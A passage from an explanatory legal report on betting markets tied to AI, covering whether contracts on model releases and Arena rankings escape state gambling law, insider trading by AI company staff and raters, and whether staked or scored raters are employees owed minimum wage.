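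The release contract also fits the meaning of "event" better, because whether a company releases a model by June is a question of whether something happens. The Nevada district judge distinguished whether the Super Bowl happens, which is the occurrence of an event, from who wins it, which is only an outcome. The appeals court also doubted that "event" ordinarily means "outcome".

The case is weaker when the dates are close together. A delay from June to August has serious consequences, but a delay from the 13th to the 14th usually doesn't. Contracts on each possible day could look like bets on the exact score of a game.

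A contract on which model leads Arena is more exposed to state bans because it depends on an outcome and its commercial effects are mostly the downstream kind that the Ninth Circuit refused to count. A weekly contract also resembles a bet on one game in a long season, since a new leader may keep the lead only until the next model release.

The exchange could point out that the court accepted weather swaps as real swaps, and even said that no state could regulate them, although the weather isn't a financial measure. A ranking of products that companies sell is arguably closer to commerce than the temperature is. The court's worry about overturning a national system of sports-betting law also applies much less to AI contracts, which are a tiny market with no comparable body of law. But the court defined a wager as money risked on any "uncertain event", so a skeptical judge could treat a bet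 on a ranking as gambling too.

The table applies each court's reasoning to contracts on a licensed exchange. The entries for AI are predictions. The table omits the Fourth Circuit because its majority judges didn't share their reasons.

| Contract | Third Circuit | Ninth Circuit | Sixth Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company releases a model by a set date | Protected from state gambling law | Probably protected | Doubtful, even if it is a swap |
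| A model leads Arena on a set date | Protected | Uncertain | Doubtful |
| A team wins a game | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |

Elections will probably be the first real test of the Ninth Circuit's approach outside sports. The court sent Kalshi's election contracts back to the district judge, who hadn't yet decided whether they were swaps. An election can move taxes, tariffs and share prices, but mostly through what the winners do later. If election contracts pass the "inherently associated" test, a contract on a model release should pass more easily. If they fail, contracts on rankings will probably fail too, but defenders of a release contract could still argue that a product launch is commercial from the start.

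### Has any state acted against contracts outside sports?

Nevada has forbidden some contracts that the federal regulator allows. In March 2025, its Gaming Control Board told Kalshi to stop offering both election and sports contracts. The board relied on state laws that cover wagers on "sporting events or other events", and "other events" could include a model release.

The orders behind the other three appeals were about sports. Tennessee Attorney General (2026), for example, describes an appeal to enforce the state's sports wagering laws. An exchange could argue that such laws don't cover AI contracts, whatever the courts decide about preemption. It would still face the state's general gambling law, which might treat a bet on a release date as a bet on chance or on a future event.

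Kalshi says a proposed order in New York might go further and shut the whole exchange. Prosecutors may not pursue a weekly AI market with 35 traders, but those traders would still lose it if the exchange closed.

A state victory over sports contracts could also hurt AI contracts. Sports made up more than 90% of Kalshi's trades in 2025 and brought in 95% of its revenue. If Kalshi lost most of that business, it would have less money to run small markets on other subjects.

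### Why an unlicensed scheme gains little

A victory for Kalshi in the Supreme Court would barely help an AI company that lets raters stake their own money. The Act doesn't displace state law for a transaction "not conducted on or subject to the rules of a registered entity". Registered entities include licensed exchanges. Although the Third Circuit ruled for Kalshi, it relied on this provision and said that Congress had provided for continued state regulation of trades off those exchanges.

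Suppose a rater stakes $8 with an AI company on whether a chatbot's answer about a drug dose is correct. If the Supreme Court adopts Kalshi's broad definition of a swap, the stake is more likely to count as one. The company would then face the federal exchange requirement as well as state gambling law, so Kalshi's victory would leave the company worse off.

A defeat for Kalshi could help the company if the Court reads "swap" narrowly, because the company would then face only state gambling law. The worst result for the company would be a ruling that reads "swap" broadly but still lets states enforce their gambling laws. Both federal and state rules could then apply to the $8 stake, and a licensed exchange would also lose its protection from state law.

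In one narrow exception, noted in Roth's dissent, the Act expressly displaces state gaming law for certain transactions exempted or excluded from the Act. A company that obtained a formal exemption from the CFTC might be able to use this provision, but operating without a license doesn't qualify.

An AI company that wants forecasts about AI results can ask a licensed exchange to list the question. The company would get a public price without running a betting scheme itself, and the exchange would have to deal with the states. This wouldn't work for checking thousands of individual answers, where it remains safer to score people's ratings without having them stake anything.

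## May AI company staff and raters bet on results they know or influence?

An employee who bets on a launch date that their AI company is keeping secret is probably committing fraud. But US derivatives law has no general ban on trading with inside knowledge, so some people who know more than everyone else may lawfully bet. That usually depends on whether they had the right to use the information for themselves. People who can influence a result also have to avoid manipulating it.

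### How the rules differ from those for shares

The main rule against insider trading in shares is the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which bans fraud in buying and selling securities. It covers two kinds of insider trading. A director who secretly buys shares before good news comes out defrauds the shareholders who sell them, because directors owe shareholders a duty. A lawyer at an outside firm may owe those shareholders no duty, but defrauds the client by secretly trading on its information. Lawyers call this second kind misappropriation.

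Most event contracts aren't securities, so the CFTC relies on Rule 180.1, which it adopted in 2011 and modeled on Rule 10b-5. According to Morrison Foerster's *Prediction Markets and the Law of Insider Trading*, the rule bans intentional or reckless fraud in connection with swaps, futures and cash commodity contracts. It doesn't require traders to reveal what they know unless silence would make something they have said misleading.

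Businesses use derivatives to protect themselves against risks that they often learn about before anyone else. A grain company whose own harvest is failing can trade grain futures before it tells the public. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that such trading usually breaks the law only if the trader owed a duty of trust to whoever supplied the confidential information, and violated it by getting or using the information deceptively.

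Someone who tests two public AI models on 500 questions and bets on the better one is therefore using their own information, while an engineer who does the same with an unreleased model is using their employer's information.

Misappropriation requires deception, and in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), a securities case, the Supreme Court said that people don't deceive a source if they tell it they plan to trade on its information. If courts apply this to Rule 180.1, an engineer who told the company before betting would have a defense to misappropriation, though the company could still fire them.

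An AI company that bets on its own launch date is using its own information, not taking someone else's. But it would commit fraud if it announced a June launch to move the price while planning to launch in August. Delaying the launch to win the bet could count as manipulation.

### What if the bet isn't a swap?

In February 2026, the CFTC said it had "full authority to police illegal trading practices" on prediction markets. That authority depends heavily on event contracts being swaps, and appeals courts disagree about whether they are. *How 'Swap' Fight Underpins Prediction Market Enforcement*, a Law360 article by Debevoise lawyers, says federal enforcement authority "hangs in the balance". If states win their cases against Kalshi, federal authorities may therefore find it harder to punish insiders.

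A Manhattan jury may soon have to decide this question in the case of Gannon Van Dyke, a US special forces soldier. Prosecutors say he helped plan the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. In the week before the raid, he allegedly bet about $33,000 on Polymarket that Maduro would soon be out of office and that US forces would enter Venezuela, and won about $400,000. He has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection began on December 7, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US soldier goes on trial over $400,000 Polymarket bets on Maduro raid*.

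Sidley's *The First Prediction Market Insider Trading Case* explains that three of the five charges depend on the Green Beret's contracts being swaps. *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps* (Tupikova, 2026) reports prosecutors' argument that the contracts "are inherently economic" and so qualify as swaps despite the recent appeals rulings for the states. The same argument would suit a contract on an AI model's release date better than one on a ranking.

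Prosecutors also charged Van Dyke with wire fraud, the use of electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property by deception. The charge doesn't require a swap, but prosecutors must show that the secret information was property. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987) that a newspaper's confidential business information was property. Military plans are a harder case, and the lawyer Marc Weinstein discusses the dispute in Hughes Hubbard's *Marc Weinstein Examines Legal Challenges in Prediction Market Insider Trading Case*. An AI company's unpublished benchmark scores look much more like the newspaper's information.

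Van Dyke's lawyer also says his client thought he had done nothing wrong because he never revealed the operation. The judge ruled that Van Dyke's lawyers can't present his compliance with nondisclosure agreements as a defense to insider trading, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026), an AI-assisted news report. By the same reasoning, a contractor who tells nobody about an unreleased AI model can still break the law by betting on it.

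**Government information.** The stricter "Eddie Murphy Rule" bars federal employees from trading derivatives for personal gain on non-public information they get through their jobs. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the employee deceived anyone. The rule is named after the star of *Trading Places*, a 1983 film in which traders try to profit from a stolen government crop report. The CFTC first used it over government information in its parallel civil case against Van Dyke, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and CFTC bring insider trading charges involving event contracts* (2026). The rule would also cover a government scientist who tests an AI model before its release and then bets on its ranking, if the contract is a swap or another derivative that the rule covers.

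In August 2026, a former White House teleprompter operator settled CFTC insider-trading charges by giving up more than $100,000 in profits, paying a $65,000 fine and accepting a three-year trading ban, according to Fortune's *Former White House teleprompter operator must turn over more than $100,000* (2026).

### The evidence against AI company insiders

In the clearest case at an AI company, OpenAI dismissed an employee after an internal investigation, Wired reported in February 2026. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, the company found that the employee had used confidential information "in connection with external prediction markets (e.g. Polymarket)". The dismissal and the finding are established, but the reports don't name the employee or say which bets were involved, and no court has examined the finding.

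The evidence about other OpenAI bets comes from trading patterns. Polymarket shows each account's trades but not necessarily the owner's name. The data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in October 2025, 13 accounts opened and bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date.

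Large bets from new accounts just before an announcement are a good reason to investigate, but they don't show who placed them or whether one person owned all 13 accounts. The owners might have acted on a rumor or a public hint.

The evidence is weaker against the four accounts that made over $13,000 from the release of GPT-5.2. The Information found the profits in trades displayed on the accounts, but the owners are only suspected of having links to OpenAI. People often bet on release dates, and some will be right by luck. If 1,000 people each make a bet with a 10% chance of winning, about 100 will win without any inside knowledge.

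Of these cases, only the one involving Google's suspected insider has led to criminal charges. In May 2026, prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, who allegedly traded on Polymarket as "AlphaRaccoon". The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he risked about $2.75 million between October 15 and December 4, 2025, and made about $1.2 million. He allegedly got the information from an internal tool with a "Google Confidential" banner and had certified that he understood the company's confidentiality policies.

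The bets were on Google's Year in Search, an annual list of popular searches, not on AI models. The CFTC's civil complaint describes at least 23 of these contracts, according to DeFi Rate's *CFTC Sues Google Employee Over Alleged Insider Trading on Polymarket*. But a secret list of top searches is much like a secret benchmark score, because both are commercial data that a company plans to publish later. Akin's *DOJ and CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases in Prediction Markets* notes that the complaints call the search data commercially valuable and say Google kept it under strict controls, which helps to show that the data was property.

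The charges are only allegations. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that Spagnuolo asked the court in September to dismiss the case, arguing that he was just gambling. Lawyers at Akin argue in Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach* that the case may also show how far US derivatives law applies to trading from abroad. This matters for AI companies because many of their staff and raters live outside the United States.

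Authorities may also be looking at outside professionals. *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) covers a reported case at an accounting firm. An auditor, like a rater, can learn an AI company's secrets without working there.

### Punishment by an exchange

An exchange can punish its customers for breaking its rules without going to court. In February 2026, Kalshi announced that it had fined a video editor who worked for the YouTube creator MrBeast, taken back the editor's profits and suspended the account. The editor had traded contracts about the channel's videos and had probably known what was in the videos before they came out. Kalshi imposed the same penalties on a political candidate who had bet on his own candidacy.

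Kalshi didn't have to prove a federal crime in either case. Levin and colleagues say some exchanges ban more kinds of insider trading than the CFTC or prosecutors may be able to pursue. A candidate's plans are his own information, for example, so betting on them may not be misappropriation. Exchange rules also apply whether or not a court considers the contract a swap.

An exchange can police only its own customers, however, and it may not know where they work. Kalshi has said it will ask traders in some sensitive markets to disclose their jobs and will set up a channel for whistleblowers, according to 商傳媒's *Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元 預測市場爆發內線交易危機* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. If Kalshi required this disclosure for AI contracts, an OpenAI engineer would have to disclose the job or lie about it, and lying would make fraud easier to prove.

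### When can a rater bet?

Raters can have an unfair advantage because they may know something secret or be able to decide the result. Levin and colleagues call these informational risk and structural risk.

The second risk is greatest when a reviewer grades an answer and also bets on the grade. Suppose traders think an AI answer is 90% likely to pass review, so a contract that pays $1 if the answer fails costs 10 cents. The reviewer buys 100 of these contracts for $10, fails the answer and collects $100. That $90 profit is probably far more than the fee for grading one answer.

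The reviewer has cheated the other traders and given the sponsor a false grade. If the contract is a swap, this could be fraud under Rule 180.1 and manipulation. If it isn't, prosecutors could still try wire fraud. In *Clase de la Cruz et al* (2026), a federal court refused to dismiss a charge over an alleged scheme to rig baseball pitches for gamblers. Those bets were placed on sports betting platforms, so prosecutors don't always need derivatives law to charge a participant who fixes the result.

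Grading honestly doesn't fully solve the problem. A reviewer who decides to fail an answer and then bets that it will fail hasn't changed the result, but still knows a verdict that the other traders don't. The sponsor probably expects reviewers to keep verdicts secret until it publishes them.

In staked rating (scheme A), raters are supposed to influence the result by doing good work. Raters who bet that their work will pass review and win by being careful harm nobody, and the sponsor has agreed to the bet. The risk is greater if raters can bet that their work will fail or arrange the verdict with a reviewer. A sponsor can greatly reduce this risk by letting raters bet only on their own success and hiding the reviewers' identities from them.

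**Unreleased models.** A contractor who tests a model before its release usually has to keep it confidential. Suppose the contractor finds that the model easily beats every public one, and bets that it will lead Arena at the end of the month. The contractor might call this a personal opinion, but it rests on access that the company gave for a different purpose. A rater who hasn't seen a new model might still infer from a sudden rush of urgent safety-testing tasks that a launch is near. That is probably confidential too.

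If a contractor passes the information to a friend who bets on it, both could still be liable. Under the law for shares, this can happen when the contractor breaches a duty for personal benefit and the friend knows it. A court would probably treat bets on AI the same way, since the CFTC modeled its rule on the one for shares.

The table gives predictions about insider trading and manipulation only. A bet that passes could still be illegal gambling or an unlicensed swap.

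| Bet | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist tests public models and bets on a ranking | Lawful | The information is the hobbyist's own |
| An employee bets on the secret date of a launch | Fraud | The employee breaches a duty to the company |
| A contractor bets on a confidential model they tested | Fraud | The contractor breaches a duty to the company |
| A contractor bets on a rival's model using only public information | Usually lawful | The contractor uses no secret, though the contract may forbid it |
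| A reviewer secretly bets on a grade and then sets it | Fraud and possibly manipulation | The reviewer fixes the result |
| A rater stakes money on passing review, as the sponsor asks | Lawful if the work is honest | The sponsor knows and agrees |

### Why staff markets are different

A company that runs a staff market (scheme D) wants employees to use inside knowledge. An engineer who knows a project is behind schedule can bet against the deadline without deceiving the company, because the company invited the bet. Colleagues who take the other side of the bet also know they may be trading with someone better informed.

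A company can't give its staff permission to bet using secrets that belong to someone else. If a customer has told an engineer in confidence that it will cancel a contract, the engineer may owe a duty to the customer as well as the employer. A sensible company would keep such subjects off its market.

The market can also create inside information. Suppose the price on a staff market implies a 20% chance that a new model will be ready by June, while the price on a public exchange implies 70%. An employee who sees the gap and bets on the exchange is misusing the company's forecast. If the company is listed and the model is important enough, buying or selling its shares could be illegal too. The company should therefore treat the staff market's prices as confidential, even if employees bet only play money.

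Employees may also be tempted to make their predictions come true. A manager who has bet heavily on a delay has a reason to let the project run late. Small prizes reduce this temptation, and the company could bar managers from betting against their own projects.

### What company policies say

OpenAI forbids employees from "using confidential OpenAI information for personal gain, including in prediction markets", according to Gizmodo. This wording doesn't ban all betting, so an employee could apparently still bet on an election, or use public information to bet on a rival's model. But it would make it hard for an employee to argue that the policy was unclear, as Van Dyke's lawyers may argue about the military's rules.

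In December 2025, The Information reported that more companies were making sure their share-trading policies also covered prediction markets. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) says the Google case shows that companies need to check this. Otherwise, a policy may apply only to securities, or mainly to directors and senior staff. But the people who know when an AI model will launch include engineers, designers and testers who may never see the company's financial results.

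Morrison Foerster recommends putting the ban in the general code of conduct, which covers all employees. It also suggests asking staff to disclose any prediction-market accounts and to certify regularly that they haven't traded on company secrets. It says a complete ban on such accounts may be prudent in highly regulated industries.

An employee code may not cover contract raters, so an AI company should put the same ban in the raters' contracts and state that it covers bets as well as leaks. A complete ban on betting would be easier to enforce than a ban on misusing secrets, but it would be hard to justify for someone who rates a few answers a week.

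### Do insider bets make forecasts better?

Robin Hanson, an economist who helped develop prediction markets, argues that they should let insiders trade. If the purpose of a market is to produce accurate prices, it needs the people who know most. Hanson accepts that their presence may discourage other traders but expects prices to be more accurate anyway. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has similarly argued that the site "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market", according to Gizmodo.

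The main objection to letting insiders bet is that they take money from everyone else. Suppose the public thinks a launch by Friday is 50% likely, and a professional trader offers to buy or sell contracts that pay $1 if it happens. Insiders know whether it will happen and always trade correctly, while outsiders buy or sell at random. The professional can't tell the two groups apart and wants to break even.

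| Share of traders who are insiders | Price to buy | Price to sell | Estimated chance after three more purchases than sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 cents | 50 cents | 50% |
| 10% | 55 cents | 45 cents | 65% |
| 50% | 75 cents | 25 cents | 96% |

With more insiders, the estimate moves faster towards the truth, as Hanson argues. But when half the traders are insiders, an outsider pays 75 cents for a contract that is worth 50 cents on public information. Outsiders who understand this will leave, and insiders will then have no reason to trade because they have nobody to profit from. A weekly AI market with 35 traders could lose them all quickly.

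A sponsor can prevent this by covering the losses itself. Hanson invented a widely used method in which an automated trader always offers a price and the sponsor's maximum loss is fixed in advance. Insiders then profit from the sponsor, which pays because it wants the forecast, and the market can work even with few outsiders.

This doesn't answer the objection about leaks. If the 13 accounts that bet on OpenAI's browser belonged to insiders, the public learned the launch date less than two days early. That helped most people little, and OpenAI lost some control over its announcement. Staff who can profit from secrets by betting also have a reason to look for secrets they don't need for their work, and colleagues may respond by sharing less.

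Insider bets would be more valuable if they revealed something important months in advance, such as a serious fault that a company was hiding from customers. Even then, traders would learn from the price only that somebody expected a delay, not why. An insider could explain the fault to a regulator without taking money from other traders.

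## Are people who bet for an AI company owed a wage?

Some people who bet for an AI company are owed a wage, whatever their contracts call them. The Fair Labor Standards Act sets a minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, unchanged since 2009, and requires time and a half for hours over 40 in a week. Independent contractors are entitled to neither. California's minimum wage is $16.90 an hour in 2026.

The act defines "employ" to include "to suffer or permit to work", which is broader than the ordinary legal meaning. Employees can't sign away their right to a minimum wage, as the Department of Labor (2026) explains in guidance on its new contractor rule. A rater who accepts a contractor agreement and agrees to risk a stake may therefore still be able to claim wages.

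### The federal test

Federal courts ask whether workers depend economically on a company for work or are in business for themselves. The Supreme Court developed this "economic reality" test in the 1940s. The Department of Labor's *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026), the proposal that led to the new rule, describes the main cases. In *United States v. Silk* (1947), the Court held that men who unloaded coal were employees because they could gain or lose only through their own labor, but that truck drivers who owned their trucks and hired their own helpers were contractors.

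*Goldberg v. Whitaker House Cooperative* (1961) is closer to AI rating. The workers made goods at home, but the Court held that they were employees because they made what the organization wanted and received "the compensation the organization dictates". Many raters also work at home, on answers the company chooses and at rates it sets.

The Labor Department has rewritten its account of the test with each change of administration. The first Trump administration issued a rule in January 2021. The Biden administration withdrew it, but a federal court threw out the withdrawal in 2022, according to Holland & Knight (2026). In 2024, the Department replaced the 2021 rule with one that used six factors. It stopped applying the 2024 rule in May 2025 and announced a replacement on November 19, 2026.

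The new rule takes effect on January 22, 2027, 60 days after publication. Until then, the 2024 text formally remains in the regulations. Courts don't have to follow either version, so the change may matter less to a rater who sues than to one who complains to the Department.

The new rule has five factors, and the first two carry the most weight. If both support the same answer, the Department considers that answer substantially likely to be right.

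The first factor is control. Raters are more likely to be classed as contractors if they choose their own hours and tasks and also work for rival companies, and as employees if the company sets their workload or effectively stops them from working elsewhere. Ordinary deadlines and quality standards don't count either way, but detailed instructions on how to work may count as control even if the company calls them quality control. A company that gives raters a long manual and watches them follow it therefore risks being treated as their employer. A scoring rule could reduce that risk, because the company can pay for accurate verdicts and let raters decide how to reach them.

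Betting could change the result under the second factor, the worker's opportunity for profit or loss. This factor favors contractor status if workers can gain or lose through their own initiative or by managing an investment, for example in equipment or helpers. It favors employee status if they can earn more only by working longer or faster.

A rater on a flat rate per task can earn more only by doing more tasks. Under scored rating (scheme B), a rater with better judgment earns more than another who works at the same speed. Under staked rating (scheme A), a rater can also lose money, and the sponsor would probably call the stake an investment.

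That argument has a weakness, because a stake doesn't buy equipment or build a business that could serve other clients. In *Rutherford Food Corp. v. McComb* (1947), slaughterhouse workers earned more if they boned meat efficiently, but the Court thought this was "more like piecework" than an enterprise that depended on "initiative, judgment or foresight". A sponsor could reply that it is paying for foresight, but raters use theirs to judge answers, not to run a business, and many employees earn bonuses for good judgment. Stakes and scores would probably move this factor a little towards contractor status without deciding it.

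The other three factors depend on the kind of rating work.

| Factor | Closer to a contractor | Closer to an employee |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | A pharmacist checks advice on drugs | The company trains beginners to rate |
| Permanence | The project ends in six weeks | Tasks continue indefinitely |
| Integration | An outside expert audits one finished model | Verdicts go straight into the next round of training |

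For the last factor, the Department contrasts an editor who is part of a digital media outlet's production process with a freelance journalist who isn't. A rater whose verdicts feed directly into a model's training looks more like the editor.

Having another source of income doesn't make someone a contractor under either the 2024 text in the eCFR or the new rule, so a student who rates answers for five hours a week can be an employee.

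### The stricter ABC test

The new federal rule doesn't replace state law, and a company has to meet whichever standard protects the worker more. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things, which King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* sets out:

- **A:** the worker is free from the company's control, both under the contract and in practice
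- **B:** the work is outside the usual course of the company's business
- **C:** the worker customarily runs an independent business of the same kind

The company loses if it fails any one prong, so stakes make little difference. Even if a stake made a rater look more entrepreneurial, the company would still have to satisfy prong B.

A company that sells ratings almost certainly can't show that its raters' work falls outside its usual business. An AI developer could argue that it sells models, not ratings, but checking outputs is a routine part of making a model. A hospital that hires people for a month to check its new chatbot has a much better argument, because its usual business is treating patients. It would still have to show that each rater has an independent business, and most people who simply signed up on a website don't have one.

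Massachusetts and New Jersey also have stricter standards than the federal one (DLA Piper, 2026). New Jersey's version of B is easier for companies in one respect, because they can satisfy it by showing that the work happens away from all their places of business. Sponsors of home-based raters would rely on this, but the raters might reply that the rating platform is itself a place of business.

California exempts some occupations from the ABC test. DLA Piper reports that a law in force since January 2026 changed some exemptions for creative professionals, consultants and technology services. A specialist might qualify for an exemption, but the state would then apply an older test with many factors, so the specialist wouldn't automatically be a contractor.

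The table gives predictions for typical cases.

| Participant | Federal test | California's ABC test |
|---|---|---|
| Closely supervised beginner, staked or scored | Probably an employee | Almost certainly an employee |
| Beginner with free hours and little supervision | Uncertain | Probably an employee |
| Pharmacist with other clients, hired for one project | Probably a contractor | Uncertain |
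| Entrant in a free forecasting tournament | Usually neither | Usually neither |

### What AI data workers have alleged

Scale AI supplies AI developers with labeled data and human ratings. Steve McKinney, a former worker, sued the company in San Francisco in December 2024. He accused it of misclassifying and underpaying people who did work such as drafting responses to questions about self-harm and violence, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024).

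Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025) reports McKinney's allegation that Scale promised $25 to $40 an hour but cut or refused payment when a task ran over its time limit. Such a limit can bring a good hourly rate below the minimum wage. If a company pays $30 for a task it expects to take an hour, and the task takes five, the worker earns $6 an hour.

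McKinney also alleged that software took periodic screenshots of workers' computers and that Scale moved people to lower-paid projects without notice. Clarkson Law Firm, which brought a class action for a Scale worker, says Scale required workers to train and learn about projects without pay. Both accounts come from workers' lawyers, and Scale disputed the claims.

The parties settled for $12.5 million. King & Siegel, a firm that represents employees in similar cases, reports that a judge has preliminarily approved the settlement, which covers people who did this work while living in California between December 10, 2020 and February 28, 2026. Because Scale settled without admitting liability, no court decided whether the workers were employees. The firm attributes the settlement partly to the difficulty of passing parts A and B. That is plausible, but defendants also settle to avoid the cost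 of a trial.

The Labor Department, by contrast, dropped its investigation of Scale, the staffing firm HireArt and the contracting platform Upwork in May 2025. The investigation had begun by August 2024. Gazetteer SF connects the decision to the Trump administration's looser enforcement on contract work. The decision didn't establish that the workers were contractors, and it didn't stop them from suing.

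Scale's competitors have faced similar claims. In May 2025, Clarkson sued Surge AI for allegedly misclassifying workers on its DataAnnotation platform and not paying them for training. Contractors have also accused Mercor, which recruits professionals to write and grade tasks for AI models, of misclassification. These cases mainly concern unpaid time and control, not betting, but they matter to a sponsor of bets because an employee's unpaid training counts as working time under any payment formula.

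In *Otey v. CrowdFlower*, an earlier crowdwork case that began in 2012, people who did small online tasks claimed that they earned less than the minimum wage. As in McKinney's case, the parties settled, here for about $585,000, so the case left no ruling on whether such workers are employees.

California officials have been more active than the federal government. A staffing app settled a lawsuit by the city of San Francisco by agreeing to pay $2.3 million and treat all its California workers as employees, according to Law360's *Staffing App Will Pay $2.3M, Treat Drivers As Employees*. Law360's *Lyft To Pay $272.5M To Settle California Misclassification Suit* reports that state officials called the Lyft settlement the largest of its kind in California. A 2020 ballot measure lets ride-hailing companies treat drivers as contractors if the companies meet certain conditions, but AI companies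 have no such exemption for raters.

### The argument for contractor status

AI data companies say people want this work because it is flexible. A rater can log in at midnight, skip a dull task or stop for a month without asking anyone. Scale told Gazetteer SF that feedback from its workers was "overwhelmingly positive". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) says clearer federal rules will also help sole proprietors, because companies will be able to hire them with confidence.

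The Labor Department also expects the rule to lead companies to create roles that wouldn't otherwise exist. It estimates that a 2% rise in the number of contractors would benefit society by about $2.63 billion a year. The 2% is an assumption, so the estimate doesn't show that the rule will create that many roles.

The companies' best legal authority is a letter from the Department of Labor (2025), first issued in 2019, about an online marketplace for services. The Department concluded that the marketplace's workers were contractors. TechServe Alliance lists the facts behind this conclusion. The marketplace didn't interview or train the workers, who chose when, where and how to work. They often used several platforms, bought their own tools and could hire helpers. They could also negotiate prices and keep customers they had met through the site.

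Raters share only some of these freedoms. They may choose their hours and use several platforms, but they usually can't negotiate the price of a task, send a helper, or build a loyal customer base. A rating company also uses their verdicts in its own product or sells them, while the marketplace connected workers with customers who wanted their homes cleaned or repaired.

Workers mainly reply that employees can have flexible hours too. Nothing in the Fair Labor Standards Act stops a company from letting employees choose when to work. But a company that owes a wage for every hour has a reason to check those hours, limit them and drop slow workers. Some raters would probably lose flexibility, while others would be paid for time they now work for free.

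### When does a contest become work?

People who enter a free forecasting tournament (scheme E) usually aren't employees. They choose whether to take part, which questions to answer and how much time to spend, and most know they will probably win nothing. But calling the scheme a contest doesn't determine whether they are employees, just as calling someone a contractor doesn't.

Two Supreme Court cases show what a judge might look for. In *Walling v. Portland Terminal Co.* (1947), railroad trainees weren't employees, partly because the company gained no immediate advantage from their work. In *Tony and Susan Alamo Foundation v. Secretary of Labor* (1985), people who worked in a religious foundation's businesses insisted they were volunteers. The Court held that they were employees because they expected food, housing and other benefits in return.

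Online platforms have had mixed results when users claim wages. In 2015, a federal judge dismissed a claim by Yelp users that they were employees owed wages for their reviews. America Online paid $15 million to settle a case brought by volunteers who had moderated its chat rooms in exchange for free or cheaper accounts. Those volunteers said they worked fixed shifts and had to file reports, which made their contribution look much more like a job.

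Suppose an AI company dismisses its raters and announces a contest. Each of 1,000 entrants must judge 500 assigned answers, which takes about ten hours, and the most accurate wins $5,000. The company gets 10,000 hours of work for 50 cents an hour. At the federal minimum wage, the same hours would cost $72,500. Entrants would have a good argument that the prize replaces wages, especially if the company uses every judgment in its product.

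The company's position would be stronger if entrants could answer as many or as few questions as they liked, if it had never paid people to do the same work, and if it made the forecasts public. A contest that satisfies the rules on prize promotions can still be unpaid work, because compliance with those rules doesn't depend on who benefits from the entrants' labor.

### Can an employee lose a stake?

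If a rater counts as an employee, requiring stakes may violate 29 CFR 531.35, a federal regulation under which employees must receive their wages "free and clear". An employer violates it if a worker hands back part of the wage, directly or indirectly, and is left with less than the minimum wage.

Suppose a rater earns $200 for 20 hours of work at $10 an hour, and loses $80 in stakes. That leaves $120, or $6 an hour. The federal minimum wage for 20 hours is $145, so the rater is $25 short.

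The sponsor owes the $25 only if the $80 counts as money handed back. The $80 almost certainly does if the sponsor requires stakes and keeps what raters lose. The nearest precedent is *Mayhue's Super Liquor Stores v. Hodgson* (1972), in which store employees had agreed to repay money missing from the cash register. A federal appeals court held that the employer couldn't use this agreement to cut their pay below the minimum wage. A stake lost on a wrong verdict is similar, because the employer makes the worker pay for imperfect work.

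The regulation can apply even if the sponsor doesn't keep the lost stakes. It covers money that goes to another person for the employer's benefit, and the sponsor benefits if losers' stakes pay for bonuses that it would otherwise have to fund. The regulation may also apply if a crypto network destroys the lost tokens so that nobody receives them, because it covers tools that employees have to buy for their work, and a compulsory stake is a similar cost of doing the job.

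| Where the $80 goes | Does it count against the minimum wage? |
|---|---|
| The sponsor keeps it | Almost certainly |
| Other raters receive it instead of bonuses from the sponsor | Probably |
| The network destroys it, and staking is compulsory | Probably |
| Strangers win it on a public exchange in the rater's free time | No |

Optional stakes are harder to classify. If raters can get the same tasks and pay without betting, a lost stake looks more like private spending. But a sponsor that gives the best-paid tasks only to people who stake money would have trouble calling the stakes voluntary.

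Later winnings don't make up for a week paid below the federal minimum wage, because the minimum generally applies to each workweek separately. If the rater wins $80 the following week, average pay over the two weeks is $10 an hour, but the sponsor still owes $25 for the first. A rater whose claim succeeds can usually recover twice the shortfall, plus legal fees.

Federal law allows some stakes in weeks without overtime. A rater paid $10 an hour for 20 hours could lose up to $55 before their pay fell below the federal minimum wage. A rater paid $20 an hour for those hours would still earn $16 an hour after the same $80 loss.

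Some states close this gap by protecting the whole wage. Section 221 of California's Labor Code bars employers from taking back wages they have already paid. The state's wage orders also forbid deductions for shortages or breakage unless the employee was dishonest, willful or grossly negligent, which doesn't cover an honest mistake about an AI answer. Under section 2802, employers must reimburse employees for necessary losses that result directly from their work, which could include a lost stake that the employer required.

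Section 193 of New York's Labor Law permits only certain deductions from wages, mostly for the employee's benefit, such as insurance premiums and pension contributions. It also bars an employer from collecting a forbidden deduction through a separate payment, so a sponsor can't pay the full wage and then ask for a stake. In both states, an employer that takes its employees' losing stakes is probably breaking the law even if it pays $50 an hour.

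Sponsors that pay in crypto must also contend with 29 CFR 531.34, a federal regulation on company-store scrip that rules out "tokens" as a way to pay wages. The regulation wasn't written with crypto in mind, but a sponsor would be safer paying at least the minimum wage in dollars.

### Bonuses instead of stakes

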